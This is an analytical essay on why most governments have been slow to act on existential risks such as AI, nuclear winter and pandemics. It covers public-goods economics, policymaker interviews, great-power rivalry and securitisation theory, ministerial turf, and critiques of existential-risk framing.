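About 30 of the UN's 193 members had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call by November 2026, though the rest had heard much the same warnings about AI. Researchers and former officials attribute this sort of reluctance to the cost of protecting everyone, rivalry between the great powers, the way ministries divide their work, and weaknesses in the idea of existential risk. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they fit different parts of the record.

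### Who pays and who benefits

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. The Global Priorities Project listed this first among its reasons why governments do too little. A country that pays for protection bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit.

Suppose a measure is worth B to the world and costs C. A purely self-interested country that receives a share s of the benefit gains sB, so it will act alone only when sB is greater than C.

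A hypothetical example illustrates how strong this effect is. A measure costs €10 million and is worth €5 billion to the world. A country with 0.07% of the world's people, roughly Finland's share, gets the same share of the benefit, or €3.5 million. It would lose €6.5 million by paying alone, even though the world would get back 500 times the cost. Twenty such countries would together gain €70 million, so the measure would easily be worth its cost if they split it.

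| Who pays | Cost to each payer | Benefit to each payer | Net result for each payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | €10 million | €3.5 million | Loses €6.5 million |
| Three countries | €3.33 million | €3.5 million | Gains €0.17 million |
| Nineteen countries | €0.53 million | €3.5 million | Gains €2.97 million |
| Twenty countries | €0.5 million | €3.5 million | Gains €3 million |

Even the group of twenty isn't stable. A country that drops out still gets its €3.5 million and saves its €0.5 million, and the other nineteen still have good reason to continue. Since three countries are enough to make the measure worthwhile, as many as seventeen could hope to let the others pay, but if eighteen try it, nobody is protected.

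A country with 4% of the world's people, close to the American share, would gain €200 million and should pay the full cost without waiting for other countries. This fits the history of asteroid tracking fairly well. American-funded surveys have found most of the known near-Earth asteroids, and every other country benefits from the surveys.

The problem is worse because future people have no vote. If counting them made the same measure worth ten times as much, the small country's share would rise to €35 million, and the country should act alone. But a government that answers only to living voters will probably ignore most of that extra value. Still, the Global Priorities Project points out that governments have considered periods of up to a million years when assessing nuclear waste storage. This may be partly because waste has to be stored in a particular place, where living people can object.

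The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual counterexample. Nearly every country ratified it, even though no central body enforced it. People alive at the time paid for benefits that will go largely to later generations. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by about mid-century.

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can provide a global public good, but its negotiators relied on national self-interest rather than generosity. American officials had calculated that for the United States, the largest economy, fewer skin cancers would justify the cost even if it acted alone. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which reduced the incentive to free ride. From 1990, rich countries also agreed to help poorer ones pay for substitutes.

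The public-goods argument is better at explaining why governments spend too little than why they oppose measures that cost them almost nothing, such as the UN panel on nuclear war. Small states have also done more than the argument predicts. Sweden, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand all sponsored proposals that would mostly benefit people in other countries. A resolution takes a few diplomats and a lot of patience, so a small country can propose one even if it could never pay for the remedy.

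### How policymakers see it

Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 policymakers who dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not always with catastrophic risk. The civil servants among them worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked for introductions to others. They interviewed each person for 30 to 80 minutes in late 2019 and 2020, then looked for recurring ideas in the transcripts.

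The interviewees had strikingly little faith in existing arrangements. In late 2019, months before the COVID-19 pandemic, a senior adviser predicted that governments would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened, just as the United States had rethought domestic security only after the attacks of September 2001.

Several interviewees blamed incentives. An epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat emergencies as unpredictable events. An international civil servant said that staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to the 24-hour news cycle, competition with other agencies for money, and the mandates that states give them. Such staff gain little by raising a danger that no state has asked about. Another interviewee thought that lack of time mattered just as much, and compared lawmakers to "single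 parents with three jobs".

Others had trouble explaining what they wanted. A health official who asks a finance ministry for "preparedness" money has to define the term and say what return the money will bring, but there is no standard definition. One interviewee did get results by persuading a senior congressional aide to change the wording of a directive, which sent a significant sum to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. He said the member of Congress didn't really understand or care about the subject.

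Nathan and Hyams argue that some risks slip off the agenda because overstretched people forget them, and that officials can fix this themselves with better language or a small budget change. They see economic and military competition as much harder to deal with, because powerful institutions have reasons to resist any change. The interviewees put more hope in scientists, companies and civil society than in new government bodies, and did not mention commissioners for future generations or similar institutions. Nathan and Hyams suggest studying whether policymakers avoid proposing reforms to their own workplaces.

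The interviews revealed no new obstacles in individual psychology. The Global Priorities Project had given psychology more weight, citing a 1992 study in which three groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold difference in the number of birds hardly changed the amount. Ministers might be equally insensitive to the difference between a million deaths and several billion. Interviews can't rule this out, because people are poor judges of their own biases.

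The sample was small, included nobody chosen for being a diplomat, and probably leaned towards people already interested in the subject. It also predates the surge of attention to AI, a surge that is a decent test of the idea that officials are simply too busy. Two-thirds of the speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI. If lack of attention had been the main obstacle, commitments should have followed quickly, but governments have mostly produced declarations and meetings.

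### Rivalry and the security of the state

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" for the process by which people come to treat a problem as a matter of survival. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures it couldn't justify in ordinary politics. In "macrosecuritisation", the thing under threat is larger than a state, such as humanity.

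Nathan Sears, whom Canada's foreign ministry hosted as a scholar in 2019–20, asked in his doctoral dissertation why macrosecuritisation, or treating a danger as a threat to everyone, so often fails. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes the abstract. He argued that no world authority can speak for humanity, so the great powers decide together whether to treat a danger this way. Within each power, people who warn that a technology endangers the species compete with people who warn that a rival will get it first. Macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

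Sears thought the outcome depended on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups arguing each case, and what leaders believed. He examined in detail the attempt to control atomic energy in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. His colleague Haydn Belfield lists these and other cases in a tribute, *Nathan Sears* (2023), and says he would have challenged Sears on some of them.

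| Danger | Did the great powers agree to treat it as a threat to humanity, in Sears's view? | How well rivalry explains the result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1942–46 | No | Well: the Baruch Plan failed because neither side would go first |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly: the five recognised powers also protected their own advantage |
| Biological weapons, 1968–72 | Yes | Poorly at first sight: the rivals signed, but the Soviet Union cheated |
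| Nuclear winter | Yes | Unclear: the warnings produced studies and appeals but no commitment |
| Climate change | No | Partly: Washington and Beijing cooperated before the Paris Agreement, but emissions kept rising |
| AI | No | Well so far: Trump rejects global rules and won't give up the American lead |

Belfield doubts that the biological weapons ban should count as a success, because the Soviet Union violated it. He also thinks Sears overlooked the limits on missile defences, a good example of rivals cooperating. Both objections are fair. The Soviet cheating supports Sears's account of how governments behave, but it undermines his claim that the ban was a case where humanity's interests prevailed.

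A better explanation for several of these cases is that rivals can agree to give up weapons they don't much want. When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States gave up little because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1976, during the Cold War, states agreed on a convention against modifying the environment for hostile purposes. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, say the convention seems to have curtailed military research on changing the weather.

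Rivalry therefore discourages action largely by raising C, the cost of acting. If a country expects a rival to exploit any restraint, that cost includes the power it might lose as well as the money it spends. The United States receives a large enough share of the world's benefit to justify funding many safety measures alone, but no budget office can estimate what a year's lead in AI is worth to it. The potential loss of power would also explain why it funds asteroid surveys, which give no rival an advantage, but refuses to slow AI development.

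*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), adds that a good argument can fail because it wins support too late. When nuclear weapons were new, many scientists and politicians wanted international control, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time more people recognised the danger, states had built their armed forces and alliances around these weapons.

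*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* also explains why voters put up with this. Many people think that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though a war would be far worse if it came. People alive today get most of the benefit from this tradeoff, while other countries and later generations carry much of the risk. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought that a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but few named it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they didn't think they could do anything about it. Each leader, with only a few years in office, has the same reason to put off dealing with the risk.

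Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, look for an explanation in ideas about time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time could run out. People have seen many states disappear but never a species like their own, which may make the claim harder to accept. This could explain some of the indifference to nuclear and climate risks, but it doesn't explain why the same governments agree on one danger and not another.

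Sears's contrast between nation and humanity can also be too sharp. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, observes that the two are often intertwined, because a state can't survive the collapse of civilisation either. Some officials avoid the language of survival. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examines 25 texts from government agencies, scientific bodies and the media. Some of the texts name adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others treat AI as a risk to manage through ordinary regulation.

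Rivalry also doesn't explain why countries outside the AI race hold back. Most of the governments that hadn't signed the Finnish-Norwegian call have no frontier AI company and no hope of leading the field. Some may not have been invited, since Norway's prime minister recruited leaders by text message. Others depend on American technology or protection, or have more urgent things to do.

Thomson considers competition between great powers the largest driver of existential risk from human activity, but he is more hopeful about what diplomats can do. A few states own most of the dangerous capabilities, so diplomats need to persuade only those states. He also notes that nuclear rivals have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Rivalry makes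 large sacrifices very unlikely, but fear sometimes makes rivals more willing to talk.

### Nobody's file

A foreign ministry can fail to act on a danger because another part of government is responsible for it. Departments for technology or finance often handle frontier AI. Britain placed its AI Security Institute in its science and technology department. The officials who handle US-China trade talks also run the two countries' AI dialogue.

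This can work well if the other department has good contacts, as those trade teams did. But a foreign ministry that isn't responsible for the subject has less reason to train people in it. One interviewee in the Nathan and Hyams study complained that "turf battles" defeat even a beautifully designed system.

Diplomats also change posts often. American foreign service officers usually move every two or three years, so a campaign as long as Sweden's on laser weapons would outlast four or more postings. Austria's work on nuclear weapons has benefited from continuity. Alexander Kmentt helped organise the Vienna conference on nuclear weapons in 2014 and presided over the first meeting of the prohibition treaty's parties in 2022. Few ministries have been able to draw on one person's experience for a single cause for so long.

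Technical staff are scarce too, as the tiny support staff of the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Hiring more scientists would help, but only if diplomats are willing to question them. Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought policymakers defer too much to technical experts. An official at the European Commission said foresight exercises remedy this by bringing out the value judgements inside a technical proposal, so that senior politicians recognise the decision as theirs to make.

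Secrecy can keep a country's diplomats from knowing what they are negotiating about. During the first American-Soviet talks on limiting missiles, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on his own delegation, which was led by a deputy foreign minister. Diplomats who lack such details can hardly improve on the proposals they are given to present.

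These obstacles slow work considerably, but leaders can get around them when they want to. Canada's prime minister took ten minutes to join the Finnish-Norwegian call. Ireland and New Zealand got a nuclear panel through the General Assembly despite their small foreign services. Poor organisation can't explain why well-staffed nuclear powers vote no. It better explains why a ministry never proposes an idea it has no objection to.

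### Objections to the idea itself

Some people hold back because they think existential risk is a bad basis for policy. They have four main objections, and all deserve an answer.

Nobody knows the odds of a global catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp report that the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one in two, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. Rees and Ord were estimating slightly different things, and nobody can check either figure.

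Such guesses become even more troublesome when researchers multiply them by the number of people who might ever live. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion lives. A finance ministry can't use arithmetic like that, because it would justify almost any spending on almost any imagined danger. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold to keep resources from going to highly improbable dangers.

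E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* replies that the scale of the harm deserves attention even if the probability is low. That is true up to a point, but it repeats the reasoning the critics object to. A stronger reply counts only people alive today. If a danger had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion of them, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, more than enough to interest a health or defence ministry. That probability is invented, and a government would still need a credible one. For asteroids, scientists and space agencies settled on a 1% threshold for warnings, so the critics' suggestion can work where someone can measure the odds.

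**Existential risk is a small group's idea.** Cremer and Kemp argue that the field grew out of an unusual set of beliefs about the value of advanced technology and enormous future populations. They point out that under Bostrom's original definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if technology stopped advancing. Most diplomats would probably consider such a future a success. The field's research centres are clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and rich donors pay for much of the work.

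Serious controversies lay behind the growing scepticism that Policy Horizons Canada noted in 2023. Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor, had lost his cryptocurrency business in November 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Bostrom had apologised in January 2023 for a racist email from the 1990s. A ministry could reasonably worry about who it would be associating with.

None of this makes a nuclear winter less likely. Governments also worried about human survival long before this movement existed, as the General Assembly's first resolution shows. Cremer and Kemp themselves accept that extinction is bad under very different ethical views. They want researchers to study extinction and catastrophe separately from arguments about what an ideal future would contain, and to let the public help decide which risks are worth running. Diplomats can easily follow the first recommendation, because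 they can negotiate a treaty on pathogens without a theory of humanity's potential.

One objection is that work on existential risk neglects people who are suffering now. Policy Horizons Canada describes critics who consider most existential risks, apart from large-scale nuclear war, too improbable or distant to deserve significant resources. They would rather spend the money on climate change and inequality. Others add that present crises weaken the institutions people would need in a later catastrophe.

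The complaint has more force when poorer countries make it. In an exchange that Belfield quotes, Sears admitted that his work had glossed over differences between people, and asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" In a 2023 reply to Sears, the scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry warned that powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. Diplomats are familiar with this suspicion. Pakistan and its partners reopened the Pact for the Future over debt and development finance. India didn't want the Security Council deciding climate matters, so it opposed the climate resolution that Russia vetoed.

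Poorer states have a strong interest in preventing a nuclear winter, but less reason to support a plan that other governments wrote and that offers them nothing in the meantime. The Finnish-Norwegian text addresses this better than most by offering expertise for every region. Policy Horizons Canada rightly rejects an all-or-nothing choice, since a government can spend a little on rare disasters and still spend most of its money on present ones.

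**Concern about existential risk could justify emergency powers.** Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a crisis by concentrating authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention powers, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war is part of why the president alone can decide to launch American nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where executives used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

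The danger could be worse with existential risk because the emergency might never end. Hobson and Corry distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which can be distant and uncertain. A government can lift martial law after defeating an invader, but it can never announce that the risk of an engineered pandemic is over. The critics' example of worldwide surveillance has a real basis, since Bostrom has discussed it as a possible protection against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation.

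Similar worries come up in narrower debates about climate change and AI. Martin, in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that people associate security language with secrecy, suspended rights and a weaker rule of law, though many governments already call climate change a security issue. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

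The measures diplomats have proposed so far are much milder than emergency rule. Testing a model before release, reporting an incident or warning a rival of a missile launch doesn't require suspending a constitution. This answers the concern about emergency powers well for now, but the answer might not hold after a serious attack. Governments that want to avoid emergency rule would do well to write ordinary rules, with courts and parliaments involved, while they still have time to debate them.

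These objections probably haven't changed many votes. When governments explain their opposition in public, they mostly cite sovereignty, duplication, cost and competition. The objections probably have more influence earlier, when an official decides whether to use the term "existential risk" in a memo to a minister.

### Naming the hazard

Many practitioners would advise that official to leave the words out and write about one hazard. Past agreements give this advice a lot of support. The blinding laser protocol, the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons each cover one kind of weapon, while the Pact for the Future mentions existential risks in general but assigns no one to reduce them. A leading AI policymaker told Nathan and Hyams that it is hard to have a meaningful conversation "when talking in very general terms". A single hazard has experts, a likely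 forum and a cost that someone can estimate.

Agreement can be hard to reach even when talks address a single named hazard. The talks on autonomous weapons have had a clear subject for thirteen years, but the consensus rule still lets a few states block a treaty.

The advice also works less well for budgets. Suppose that research on food that grows without sunlight costs €10 million. A defence ministry values it at €4 million as protection against nuclear winter, a space agency at €4 million in case of an asteroid, and a civil protection agency at €4 million in case of a super-eruption. Each department would turn the project down, although it is worth €12 million to the country. These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. Someone has to add up the benefits across hazards, and that person needs a general term, even if it is only "severe global disasters".

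Nathan and Hyams also think the general term, though it may put off officials, could help the public see a common problem and press for changes that no department would make by itself. So an ambassador in Geneva might do best to talk about pathogens, while a president trying to get several ministries or an electorate to act may need the broader idea.

For diplomats who choose to focus on one hazard, Thomson recommended starting with nuclear weapons, "the currency in which great powers still deal", because governments have decades of practice and can verify the results more easily. He hoped progress there would lead to agreements on AI and biology. That was sensible advice in 2023, but an agreement on AI has since come before progress on nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and seven months later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel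 for AI incidents.
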